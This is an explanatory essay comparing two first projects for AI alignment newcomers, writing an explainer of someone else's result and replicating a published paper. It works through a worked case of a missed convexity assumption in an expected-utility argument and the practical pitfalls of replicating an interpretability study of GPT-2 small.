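# Writing explainers or replicating papers as a first project in AI alignment research

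## The two exercises and the research they prepare for

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The field is young, and in *AI safety technical research* the careers organisation 80,000 Hours tells people who want to enter it to expect some self-study. Two common suggestions for how to begin are to write an explainer, which makes someone else's result or argument easier to understand, and to attempt a replication, which means reimplementing a published experiment to see whether its result appears again.

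A newcomer who can program, has worked through an introductory course and has three or four weeks free can probably do only one of the two exercises properly. Four weeks is about 160 working hours, which is more than some programmes ask for. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, a free online course, allots 25 hours to a project that ends in a published write-up. But a thorough replication can take longer than a month. In a hiring post quoted by 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team gave the ability to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in "a few hundred hours" as a rough test for engineers.

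An explainer takes only time, but a replication may also require some money, usually a small amount, for rented processors or access to a model. Before expanding its scheme, BlueDot Impact had made 77 quick grants totalling just over $50,000. Most of them paid for computing or model access, typically a few hundred dollars each.

### What counts as an explainer

The Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post and discuss their work, has its own word for explainers: distillations. Raemon, in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, the forum's reference entry on the subject, defines distillation as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. (In machine learning the word also names a way of training one model on another model's outputs. That technique plays no part here.)

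This definition covers explainers that take very different amounts of work. The simplest is a summary of one paper, which keeps the original's structure and shortens it. In the most demanding kind, the writer finds new examples, changes the notation, and sometimes reorganises the argument around a different central idea. Both count as explainers as long as the underlying result is someone else's. People who advise newcomers to "write a distillation" often don't say which kind to attempt.

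### Three strengths of replication

Replication varies just as much, and here the differences change what a success means.

The weakest form of replication is to run a paper's own code on its own data. This can still take work, since research code often has missing dependencies or thin instructions, but getting the same result shows little about the claim. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that the result may still be wrong if the code, the data or the description contains an error. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, describe an example from metric learning, where the aim is to train a network so that similar items end up close together. Papers in that area credited their gains to new metric-learning methods, but their networks also used different layers and a different optimiser from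 the older methods they were compared against, which made the gains look misleadingly large. A faithful rerun of such a paper would reproduce the published numbers without correcting the unfair comparison.

In a reimplementation, the newcomer writes new code from the paper's description and checks whether the same pattern emerges. A match is stronger evidence than one from rerunning the original code, because bugs in that code don't carry over. A mismatch is harder to interpret because the original may be wrong, the newcomer may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out a detail that matters. Raff and colleagues call this kind of work labour-intensive and highly understudied. The most notable effort they cite is Raff's earlier attempt to reimplement 255 papers.

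A replication can also test whether the claim holds on a new model. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) calls a related idea conceptual replicability. A medical result that lacks it may depend on an unobserved quirk in how a hospital's data came about, in which case the result will not reappear in practice. The same worry applies to alignment, where a mechanism that researchers find in one small language model might be an accident of how that model was trained.

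This last kind of test is also an extension, meaning a change made after a successful replication, such as a new model, dataset or question. If a newcomer goes straight to the new model and doesn't find the effect, they can't tell whether the claim is false for that model or their code is wrong. Reproducing the original result first removes much of that doubt.

Machine-learning researchers disagree about what "reproducible" and "replicable" mean. Raff and colleagues, adapting definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, call a result "reproducible" when a different team gets it with the original code and data, and "replicable" when that team uses different code, different data or both. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS conference's reproducibility programme, uses "replicable" only for results that hold on different data,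 and "robust" for results that hold when reimplemented. A newcomer who reads that a finding "replicates" should therefore check whether the code, the data or both changed.

### Empirical and conceptual agendas

Which exercise makes sense depends partly on what the newcomer hopes to do later. 80,000 Hours place most technical work on a spectrum from empirical to conceptual research agendas. Researchers test the claims of empirical agendas mainly by experiments on AI models, and those of conceptual agendas mainly by argument, definition or proof.

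Mechanistic interpretability is an empirical agenda that studies how a neural network works by examining its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). For example, a researcher might claim that a handful of components in a small language model handle one grammatical task. The researcher can test this claim by disabling those components and checking whether the model gets worse at the task while doing most other things about as well as before.

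*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is an example of a conceptual agenda. It describes a model that predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief who can tamper with the camera. The model's internal state might contain the information that the valuables are gone, even though the picture it predicts looks normal. The problem is how to train the model to report that information, and not merely what a human would conclude from the picture. Researchers work on this largely by proposing a training method and then searching for a conceivable case in which it would reward the wrong sort of answer. Experiments on present models can suggest ideas, but none settles the problem.

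Conceptual agendas in this broad sense include mathematical ones. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) distinguishes mathematical work from more philosophical work by its output. Mathematical work aims at a theorem or a new formal framework. In the more philosophical work, mathematics is one good tool for checking whether somebody has solved the problem, but the arguments are rarely watertight and depend heavily on judgement.

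The two kinds of agenda also differ in their feedback loops, meaning the time between doing something and learning whether one did it well. This can be hours in the interpretability example but very long in theoretical research. Rogers-Smith warns that people easily get lost in theoretical research that does nothing for alignment, so he thinks theorists need especially good research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in.

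### The jobs at the end

Rogers-Smith's guide, which takes its list of roles almost entirely from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, divides research jobs by whether a person leads projects or contributes to them. Leads add value mainly by choosing good projects, and contributors mainly by carrying projects out quickly. The roles overlap, since contributors still decide how to proceed when something breaks and leads in empirical work still write code. The guide also lists professors and pure software engineers, but three other roles cover what most newcomers have in mind.

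| Role | Main task | Programming | Research taste | Knowledge of alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research engineer | Carry out experiments that others propose | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Empirical researcher | Propose and lead experiments on current systems | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Theorist | Propose and lead work done mostly by thinking and writing | Little | Extremely strong | Strong |

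The ratings are Rogers-Smith's and reflect the job market of 2022. Job titles do not always follow the division. DeepMind had separate research scientists and research engineers, while Anthropic called everybody a member of technical staff. Junior jobs in theoretical research were very rare, and he knew of them only at the Alignment Research Center. 80,000 Hours later found some at the large AI companies and more in universities, but still fewer openings in theoretical than in empirical work.

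The standard advice follows these roles closely. Rogers-Smith calls replications essential for people who want contributor jobs in empirical research and useful for those who want to lead it. He suggests that people drawn to conceptual work read and distill one researcher's output, to absorb that person's view of the problem and find out whether they enjoy the work. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* (2022), by Frances Lorenz with Richard Ngo, recommends the same pairing, as does 80,000 Hours.

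That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guides are not independent. Rogers-Smith links to Ngo's advice on replication, and 80,000 Hours cites both. None of the guides reports following up with people who took the advice. The advice on explainers also has less support than the advice on replication, since Rogers-Smith prefaces his suggestions for testing one's fit for conceptual research with "I don't really know, sorry".

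Some advice and training also favour empirical work. In his later *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo writes that most people who have decided on alignment research, and who are not already machine-learning researchers, should prioritise improving their empirical skills. In 2022 Rogers-Smith listed MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, among the ways to try out conceptual research, but 80,000 Hours later described its mentors as focusing primarily on empirical work.

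### Where the advice came from

The case for explainers goes back to Chris Olah and Shan Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online journal *Distill*. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the later trouble caused by writing software in a way that saves time now. Olah and Carter argued that a research field builds up a similar debt when its members publish ideas without digesting them, because every new researcher then has to work through the accumulated poor explanations, clumsy notation and bad abstractions.

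Their central argument is that work on an explanation saves more effort the more readers it has. If each of N researchers writes up their own ideas and reads everyone else's, each spends roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b the effort of understanding one colleague's. Extra work on an explanation raises a but lowers b, which is multiplied by the size of the group. If ten more hours of work on a text save each reader half an hour, the work breaks even at twenty readers. Olah's own posts averaged over 100,000 readers, so according to the essay, saving each reader one second saved about 30 hours in total. A newcomer's first post will have far fewer readers, which weakens the argument in proportion.

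This essay is a somewhat odd source of advice for beginners. Olah and Carter held that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, and said that a field cannot hand the job to "less skilled non-experts". They wanted distillation to be a recognised research role beside those of the theorist and the experimentalist, and complained that it had no career path. They said less about what explaining does for the explainer, mainly that failure to explain an idea well is often a sign of not understanding it well. *Distill* did not last as a venue for such work. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*, part of an index of the journal, shows yearly volumes only from 2016 to 2021. The appeal reached alignment in 2022 with John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers*, and within months Rogers-Smith's guide recommended distilling to would-be theorists.

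Replication came to alignment from self-taught machine learning. Rogers-Smith points readers to OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course full of implementation exercises, and to a 2018 blog post on lessons from reproducing a reinforcement-learning paper. He recommends replication because it resembles implementing a new algorithm "with training wheels". The learner knows that the algorithm works and what good performance looks like, so a bad result points to a mistake they can look for. Lorenz and Ngo add that early independent work should focus on learning and practising skills, leaving novel contributions for later.

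Bootcamps then turned this practice into scheduled courses. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote a deep-learning curriculum for self-study, though 80,000 Hours thought it very hard to follow without a mentor. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a London course built on coding exercises, adopted Hilton's curriculum. Many of ARENA's exercises reproduce published results.

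The two recommendations began as answers to different problems, since Olah and Carter were worried about readers and the coding courses were written to help learners.

### Three separate questions

One exercise can be better than the other in several ways. BlueDot Impact tells participants in its alignment course that a project should let them apply what they have learned, build a portfolio and make a valuable contribution to the field. A project can do well on one of these aims and badly on another.

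Rogers-Smith lists DQN, a well-known algorithm for learning to play video games, among the easier replications in reinforcement learning. Someone who builds it from scratch may learn a great deal, but other people don't need another copy. By contrast, repairing the broken code of a recent safety paper, which BlueDot Impact recommends to software engineers as a project of under a week, may save every later user a day of frustration while teaching the person who does it little about the paper's question. Similarly, a tenth introduction to a famous argument can sharpen its writer's understanding without helping readers who already have nine.

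Evidence of ability has to be visible to other people. An unpublished replication may teach a newcomer a lot, but an employer won't see it. Rogers-Smith ranks a replication with public code above a bare replication, and ranks one with both public code and a blog post about what the newcomer learned higher still. The best item on his scale therefore includes explanatory writing, though about the newcomer's own work rather than someone else's.

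The remaining questions are which exercise teaches more, which gives better evidence of ability, and which is more useful to others. Experiments on learning can help answer the first, employers and mentors can report what persuades them, and usefulness depends on whether anyone reads the explainer or builds on the code. Few studies compare the two exercises directly, with similar newcomers doing one or the other, so much of the case for either has to rest on practitioners' advice, participants' self-reports, and experiments from other fields.

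## How writing an explainer works

How much a newcomer learns from writing an explainer depends partly on which of their mistakes they discover. There is no standard procedure, but a careful writer chooses a source, reconstructs its argument from memory, looks for missing steps, invents examples, writes a draft, tests it on a reader and checks it with the original author. Each step catches only some of the mistakes.

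### Wentworth's two roles

Wentworth wrote *Call For Distillers* because he thought that many alignment researchers explain their results badly, and that those who explain them better lose a lot of time doing so. He gave one of his own posts as an example. He published it about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took so much work, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good.

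Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller works alone from published research. They explain why a result matters and what its author hopes to use it for, find new examples, and reduce the argument to a central intuitive story. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment for a wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team, as Mark Xu did with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, and regularly writes up what they are thinking. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders follow the work, and a good example can also speed up the research.

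Wentworth expected the scarce skills for independent distillers to be inventing examples and finding the intuitive story in a body of mathematics. He also wanted people who write and draw clearly, and who do most of the work of closing the communication gap between researcher and reader. Adjuncts need to write decent things quickly without too much perfectionism, but he thought their main difficulty would be finding somebody to work with.

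He advises would-be independent distillers to pick some research and explain it. They will soon have samples to put in a grant application, though good ones may take practice. He advises would-be adjuncts to just ask researchers, which he says works surprisingly well. To prove themselves first, adjuncts can explain some of a researcher's public work, or interview the researcher about one part of it and write that up.

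This is one researcher's account of the help he would like, written before he could know how well newcomers would provide it. He also didn't list the ability to tell whether an argument is correct, which matters a good deal for an explainer of his own work.

### Choosing a source

After the response to his call, Wentworth published *[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (2022) as an experiment. It gave a short mathematical argument with no examples or motivation, and he hoped somebody else would write a readable version. Another user offered $500 for one, and Thomas Kwa wrote it under the title *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions*.

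Kwa came to doubt that a request from the author is good evidence that people need an explainer. After explaining one of Wentworth's posts, he thought that its main point was fairly obvious and that Wentworth already wrote better than most alignment researchers, so explaining other people's work would have been more useful. He suggested Christiano's blog posts, which are known for being hard to understand, and ideas that researchers are too busy to write down.

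A few conversations with intended readers might have shown this sooner. *User interviews for everything* recommends writing only the headings of a piece, collapsing them in a document, and watching which ones people open. This shows whether anyone is curious about the subject, but not whether the source is right, and a writer who chose the source out of admiration may never check.

### Reconstructing the argument

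The next step is to close the source and write out its argument from memory. Wentworth's argument concerns an agent that doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. Each action A has a payoff u(A, X) if the world is X. An action is Pareto-efficient if no other available action does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.

1. If the agent's choice is Pareto-efficient, there are positive weights P(X), one for each world, such that the choice maximises the weighted sum of its payoffs, Σ P(X) u(A, X).
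2. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change which action is best, so one can scale the weights to add up to 1. They then look like probabilities, and the weighted sum is an expected utility.
3. Now let the agent see some evidence before it acts, so that it needs a rule giving an action for each possible observation. When it picks the action for one observation, only the worlds that would produce that observation matter.
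4. The weighted sum over those worlds equals the probability of the observation times the expected payoff given the observation. The probability doesn't depend on the action, so the agent can ignore it and maximise the conditional expected payoff.

Kwa illustrates step 3 with someone choosing a restaurant from online reviews. If the reviews give one restaurant 4.8 stars and another 4.5, the diner has no reason to consider worlds in which the reviews would have been different. The conclusion is that an agent can act as if it were updating probabilities on evidence without knowing what probability is.

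Reconstruction exposes any line that the writer can't connect to the one before. Steps 3 and 4 are easy to check this way, because a writer who has forgotten them can derive them again. But a writer can write down step 1 from memory without knowing why it is true, and the page will look just as complete.

### Looking for missing steps

Rereading the source line by line catches mistakes that are visible in the text. One person hoping to write an explainer asked Wentworth whether some probabilities were missing from his sums, and he confirmed that this was a typo.

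Writing an explainer also reveals where the original reasoning is too thin. Kwa couldn't see why Wentworth's set-up needed several decisions, when a poker player wondering about an opponent's next move seemed to be enough. Wentworth's first answer didn't satisfy him, and Wentworth agreed that it wasn't very good. His second answer gave a reason that the original post hadn't spelled out. With only one decision, an observer can always redescribe the agent as caring about the observation itself rather than the world behind it. With many decisions based on different observations, the combined observations may hold more information than the world does, so it becomes simpler to describe the agent as caring about the world. Kwa developed this exchange into the last part of his explainer, which he labelled more speculative.

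Assumptions that appear nowhere in the text are harder to find. Wentworth attached three caveats to his argument, but none concerns whether the weights in step 1 exist. He assumed that one action doesn't affect the information available to another, and that acting on an observation has no effect in worlds where the agent doesn't make that observation. He also noted that the conditions he derived allow more than one way of behaving.

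### Inventing an example

A writer can find such an assumption by inventing an example, because they have to put numbers where the source has symbols. For example, a street seller might have to decide what to stock before knowing the weather. In the table, p is the weight on a sunny day and 1 − p is the weight on a rainy one.

| Stock | Payoff if sunny | Payoff if rainy | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
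| Umbrellas | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − p) |
| Newspapers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ice cream | 3 | 0 | 3p |

Newspapers are Pareto-efficient, since umbrellas do worse in the sun and ice cream does worse in the rain. If step 1 were true as stated, some value of p would make newspapers the best choice. But newspapers do at least as well as umbrellas only if p is 2/3 or more, and at least as well as ice cream only if p is 1/3 or less, so no value of p works. A seller who stocks newspapers therefore chooses efficiently but doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

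The writer now has to work out what would fix step 1. Suppose the seller can stock half umbrellas and half ice cream, earning half of each payoff. This brings in 1.5 whatever the weather, which beats newspapers in both worlds, so newspapers are no longer efficient. The efficient choices are now umbrellas, ice cream and any split between them, and with p = 1/2 these are all equally good and no other option is better. Step 1 therefore depends on the agent being able to mix its options. For any two options and any proportions, there must be an option whose payoff in every world is the average of theirs, weighted in those proportions. Mathematicians call this condition convexity.

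If the seller has room for only one kind of stock, tossing a coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream might work instead. But 1.5 is then only an average, and on any given rainy day the seller earns either 3 or nothing. To say that the coin toss beats a guaranteed payoff of 1, the writer has to assume that the seller judges gambles by their average payoff. That assumption is itself part of expected-utility reasoning, so the writer has found a second assumption while repairing the first.

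Abram Demski had already worked through this in *Complete Class* (2018), four years before Wentworth's post. His example has three options, with payoffs of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two worlds. An agent that maximises expected utility would never choose (2, 2), whatever probabilities it gave the two worlds, but (2, 2) counts as efficient unless the agent can mix the other two options by tossing a coin. Demski saw that describing these mixtures with probabilities was awkward in an argument for using probabilities, and he sketched a way to treat the coin tosses as part of the world.

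He also gives the proof. When the agent can mix freely, its attainable payoffs form a shape with no dents. The payoffs that would improve on an efficient choice form a separate region, so a straight line (or its equivalent in higher dimensions) can separate the two, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the weights. Without mixing, the payoff from newspapers lies in a dent between those from umbrellas and ice cream, and no such line exists.

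Comparing the source with another statement of the same theorem would also have revealed the condition. *A fungibility theorem* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, includes convexity among the theorem's conditions. Its conclusion is also weaker than Wentworth's, since it allows some weights to be zero. Wentworth's positive weights do exist when a finite list of options can be mixed freely, but they may not exist when the range of options is continuous. Suppose the available payoffs are all non-negative pairs (x, y) with x² + y² at most 1. The pair (1, 0) is efficient, but it is best only if the second world has a weight of zero. Zero weights would cause a problem in step 4, because an observation that occurs only in worlds with zero weight has zero probability, and the argument no longer constrains what the agent does after seeing it.

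A commenter under the same post also pointed out that an agent may need different weights for different sets of options. Suppose it picks (0, 1) over (2, 0) on Monday and (1, 0) over (0, 2) on Tuesday. Each choice is efficient on its own, but Monday's requires giving the second world at least twice the weight of the first, and Tuesday's requires the reverse. If the world is the same on both days and the payoffs add up, the agent ends with (1, 1) when the opposite choices would have given it (2, 2). So an explainer should also make clear that the claim is about an agent's whole plan, and that a series of separately efficient choices may not satisfy it.

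### How the post and its explainer handle the gap

Wentworth simply states that Pareto efficiency implies positive weights. He has some excuse, since he presents step 1 as the usual set-up for such arguments and makes his own contribution afterwards. Kwa calls step 1 a well-known result in economics and states it without the mixing condition. He has less excuse, because he opens with a poker player who has never studied probability.

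Kwa did invent examples, but his main one starts too late in the argument to expose the problem. The restaurant example takes a diner who already maximises a weighted sum and shows that this diner conditions on the reviews. This makes steps 3 and 4 much clearer but does not address step 1. The mistake is easy to make because writers most readily think of examples for the part of an argument they understand best.

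Replacing symbols with words during drafting brings further risks. Kwa tells his poker player that being efficient means never choosing an option that is worse than another in all possible worlds. The actual condition is stricter. Suppose the options pay (1, 1) and (1, 2) across two worlds. Choosing (1, 1) satisfies Kwa's version because the options tie in the first world, but it isn't Pareto-efficient. His sentence is easier to read than the correct one, and few readers would notice the difference.

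Some writers find it easier to draft for a specific audience. *To write better, just explain it to someone* recommends this, though its author admits to drifting towards the kinds of argument that the same audience liked before. This drift helps with tone but may hurt accuracy. For example, someone who writes for readers used to hearing that efficient agents maximise expected utility will feel little pressure to justify the claim.

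### Watching someone read

*How to Make Your Article Change People’s Minds or Actions* recommends testing a draft much as a start-up tests an app. The writer finds someone from the intended audience, starts a video call, and watches them read while they say what they are thinking. Even one reader is worth having. Readers who think aloud reveal problems they may not consider worth mentioning in written comments, the usual form of feedback from friends, such as a sentence they had to read twice.

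Technical writers have used this method for decades. In the 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Communications Design Center developed "protocol-aided revision". *Learning from Usability Testing* (1994) describes how readers thought aloud as they worked with a document, and writers used what they heard to revise it. In *Best Tech Writing Tip Ever*, Johnson (2007) reported that he learned more from watching someone follow his instructions for 20 minutes than he would have from checking them himself for three days. This is one writer's impression, but it is plausible because a writer who already knows what a sentence means may not see how else it could be read.

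Asking for open-ended feedback can be much less useful than asking readers precise questions. *Some hidden time sinks of the writing process* draws this lesson from a feedback circle, where readers offered many ideas for expanding a draft but none for making its argument clearer.

The best precise questions to ask in an explainer are ones the text doesn't already answer. Kwa could have shown readers the street seller's three options and asked what weights would lead someone to choose newspapers. Readers who had only followed the prose would have had to stop and think, and anyone who worked through the numbers would have found the condition Kwa had left out.

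Without a question like that, a reading test mostly detects confusion. A writer can see someone get stuck on faulty software instructions, but someone reading a smooth argument with a false step may not even slow down. Wentworth suggested that the funder judge bounty entries by reading the explainer and checking whether the original title now made sense as a description of the idea. If it did, the funder had probably understood. This test has the same limitation, because an explainer can pass it with step 1 exactly as Kwa left it.

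### Checking with the author, and what it cost

The original author can best judge whether the writer has misread them, but is unlikely to notice an assumption they left out. Authors also check some things more closely than others. When discussing Wentworth's request, Kwa proposed an example with ten possible worlds and 64 combinations of observations, and counted how many ways of behaving were consistent with the theory. Wentworth replied that he hadn't checked the mathematics but that the argument was qualitatively correct. Kwa later marked the numbers as wrong and referred readers to the corrected ones in his explainer. If he had taken Wentworth's reply as approval, the explainer would have included the wrong numbers.

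Kwa estimated that the whole job took about three days, including only two or three hours to understand the mathematics. He sent Wentworth several drafts and discussed them with him, which took about two hours of Wentworth's time. Kwa still wasn't satisfied with the result and thought he had used far too many words on a simple point.

Wentworth had estimated that writing the explanation himself would take about a full day, or three to four hours if the idea was already fresh in his mind. Assuming an eight-hour day, Kwa's three days of work saved him about six hours at best and one or two at worst. These are rough estimates about a single post, and its author was an unusually fluent writer, but they suggest that an explainer is not worthwhile if its only purpose is to save the author time.

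Nobody ever judged whether Kwa had earned the $500. The funder spent two hours reading both posts and gave up, saying they would have to interpret the original themselves before they could judge whether Kwa had captured it. They were still willing to pay if someone they trusted vouched for the explainer.

### Why mistakes survive

Other writers may have left out an assumption from the same family of theorems on a much larger scale. For about fifteen years, people writing about AI risk have cited "coherence theorems" to claim that an agent is liable to choose a strategy dominated by another available strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley went through the theorems they cite and argued that none of them establishes this.

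Several of the theorems don't concern dominated strategies at all. The complete class theorem, which Demski explains, does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is somebody who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, and it may well not. The street seller's table also assumes completeness, because it gives every outcome a number. Thornley thought that anybody could have spotted the error by looking up the theorems, yet it seemed to have gone uncorrected for more than a decade.

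A critic in the comments denied that this was an error. The critic argued that any English version of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions, and that the writer's job is to state the ones that the audience might reject or that limit where the theorem applies. Thornley replied that writers who understood the point could have added it in a few words. The critic's standard is sensible, and by that standard an explainer of Wentworth's post should mention mixing, because without it the conclusion is false in the street seller's case.

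Kwa worked through the mathematics, asked a question that improved the argument, invented examples and sent drafts to the author, which is most of what a careful writer can do. His statement of step 1 still omits the mixing condition, and the post reads just as well without it. He may have thought the condition too obvious to mention, or he may never have noticed it. Readers can't tell which from the explainer, and nothing that happened while he was writing it would have forced him to notice the condition.

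## How replicating a paper works

While Kwa was writing his explainer, only a reader who happened to ask the right question could have shown him that he was wrong. Someone who replicates an experiment can compare their number with the published one. This is a firmer check, but some mistakes produce a number that looks right, and a correct number can look wrong if the paper measured something slightly different.

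A careful replicator chooses a paper they can finish replicating, picks one claim from it and writes down the result they expect. They build the smallest version of the experiment, debug it and compare their result with the published one. If the two differ, they try to explain why before extending the work.

### Choosing a paper

Richard Ngo wrote the part of Lorenz's guide on replication. He tells newcomers to pick whichever paper will teach them the most, but to start very simple, because finishing too quickly is much better than getting stuck halfway. The goal is a finished piece of work they can show others. He advises people who are new to machine learning to start with something like image classification, where the network learns from labelled examples, rather than with an alignment paper or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

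The difficulty of replicating a paper depends as much on the number of parts that have to work together as on the size of the model. Matthew Rahtz learned this from an eight-month project, which he described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He recommends papers with few interacting parts. If two components of a system both learn, a failure in one can look like a failure in the other.

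*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is one paper that suits a newcomer who already knows the basics. It explains how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes one kind of sentence. The model is long out of date, but anyone can download it already trained, and many of the experiments run on the modest processors that Google's Colab service sometimes offers for free. ARENA offers its exercises on this paper as sample material for replication.

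### Isolating one claim

In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. It can be solved by finding all the names, dropping any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something close to this using 26 of its 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another.

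Replicating all of "Interpretability in the Wild" is too large a goal for a first attempt. The paper introduces a new method, sorts attention heads into seven classes and tests the whole explanation against three criteria. But it also contains smaller claims that a newcomer can check separately. The smallest is that GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the correct name, "Mary". A larger claim is that certain heads carry information about the repeated name from the second "John" to the end of the sentence. The claim that 26 heads account for most of the model's performance on this task is much harder to test.

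*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook of working code that accompanies the popular interpretability library TransformerLens, covers the first two steps but stops well short of the third. Its author says they are skimping on rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly. A newcomer can sensibly stop there too, provided they don't claim to have replicated the paper.

### Writing down what should happen

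The main measurement is the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, so anything that raises both equally, such as context that calls for a person's name, cancels out.

Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other name. The correct name scored higher than the other in 99.3% of sentences, and its probability averaged 49%. A newcomer should write down these figures and exactly what each one measures before running anything.

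Someone who skips the second part could expect 99.3% accuracy, measure 79.7%, and waste days looking for a bug that doesn't exist. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports the lower figure for GPT-2 small on the same task and describes it as within the expected range. The two results probably don't conflict. The 99.3% figure only requires "Mary" to score higher than "John", whereas the 79.7% figure seems to require "Mary" to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, including "the" and "them".

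It also helps to predict how the model does the task before looking at how it works. The TransformerLens demo considers two possibilities. The model might copy both names to the end of the sentence and then erase the repeated one, or something might stop it from attending to the repeated name. In the first case, the final answer should come mostly from the layers that process each position separately, and in the second, mostly from attention heads. The second turns out to be closer to the truth. The demo's predictions drew on knowledge of the paper, but a student who writes down a guess before looking will find out whether their picture of the model was any good.

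### The smallest version

The TransformerLens demo begins with one sentence. GPT-2 small gives the correct answer, "Mary", a probability of 70%, compared with 4.7% for "the" and 4.5% for "John", so the model can do the task at least once. The demo then uses eight sentences, made from four templates. Each template appears twice, with a different one of its two names repeated each time. This cancels the model's slight bias towards "John" over "Mary", which is present whatever the sentence. The average logit difference across the eight sentences is 3.55.

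The next step is to find out where in the model the answer comes from, using activation patching. This technique needs a pair of sentences that differ in one detail. The clean sentence is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". In the corrupted sentence, Mary gives the bag, so the correct answer changes to "John". The student scores both sentences as Mary's logit minus John's, so the score should be positive for the clean sentence and negative for the corrupted one.

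The student runs the model on the clean sentence and saves its activations. They run it on the corrupted sentence to get a baseline. Then they run the corrupted sentence again, replacing the activation at one chosen place in the model with the one saved from the clean run, and let the rest of the computation continue. The scores in this table are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Run | Who gives the bag | Change inside the model | Mary's logit minus John's |
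| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | John | None | 3 |
| Corrupted | Mary | None | −3 |
| Patched | Mary | One activation copied from the clean run | 1.5 |

The recovery score measures how much of the clean behaviour the patch brought back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The score here is (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5/6 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The score is negative if the patch makes things worse and above 1 if it overshoots.

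The same information can sit in several successive layers, so patching any one of them may restore most of the score. Recoveries can therefore add up to far more than 1, and a recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the patched component is responsible for three-quarters of the behavior. arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, an unofficial study guide to the ARENA exercises, also warns that the recovery becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. If they were 0.2 and −0.2, a change of 0.1 in the patched score would move the recovery by 0.25. With the scores in the table, the same change would move it by less than 0.02.

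*How to Think About Activation Patching* argues that the sentences should be so similar because most of the model's processing is the same whichever name is repeated, so patching isolates the part that differs. However, the test cannot detect anything the two sentences have in common. A head that helps the model recognise that a name should come next could be essential to the task and still have a recovery of zero.

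The demo patches every layer at every position, which takes 180 runs for sentences of 15 tokens. The clean and corrupted sentences differ only in the name just before "gave", and in the early layers, patching at that position produces nearly all the recovery. Around layers 7 and 8, the recovery shifts to the last word, "to". Patching the 144 heads one at a time then shows which ones move the information between those positions. Anyone with the code can run these experiments without training a model.

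### A wrong number that looks right

Models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and a token usually includes the space before it. In GPT-2, "Mary" with a space in front and "Mary" without one are different tokens. Since the test sentence ends with "to", the model should produce the version with the space. A student who looks up the version without it will still get a logit difference, possibly a positive one, but it will compare two tokens that were unlikely to come next. Printing the model's ten most probable next tokens reveals the mistake, because the name at the top of the list has a space in front of it.

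Differences in sentence length cause a subtler problem. Suppose a student changes the end of the demo's last template to "gave milk to" instead of "gave a drink to". Two of the eight sentences are now one token shorter than the rest. The software processes all eight together, so it adds a blank token to each of the shorter ones. If the blank goes at the end, code that reads the prediction at the last position will read the model's prediction for the token after the blank, not the one after "to".

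The original logit differences for those two sentences were 2.6 and 5.8. If the two names happened to score equally after the blank, both differences would become zero and the average over the eight sentences would fall from 3.55 to 2.51. The new average looks reasonable because it is positive and about the right size, and the student could easily attribute the drop to the wording they had just changed.

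One obvious check, that the corrupted average is the negative of the clean average, would miss the blank-token error. In the demo, the averages are 3.55 and −3.55. They must be opposites because the corrupted sentences are the same eight sentences with each pair swapped, so a student whose averages aren't opposites has paired the sentences or answers wrongly. But both sentences in the affected pair are equally short, so a student with the blank-token error would get 2.51 and −2.51 and pass.

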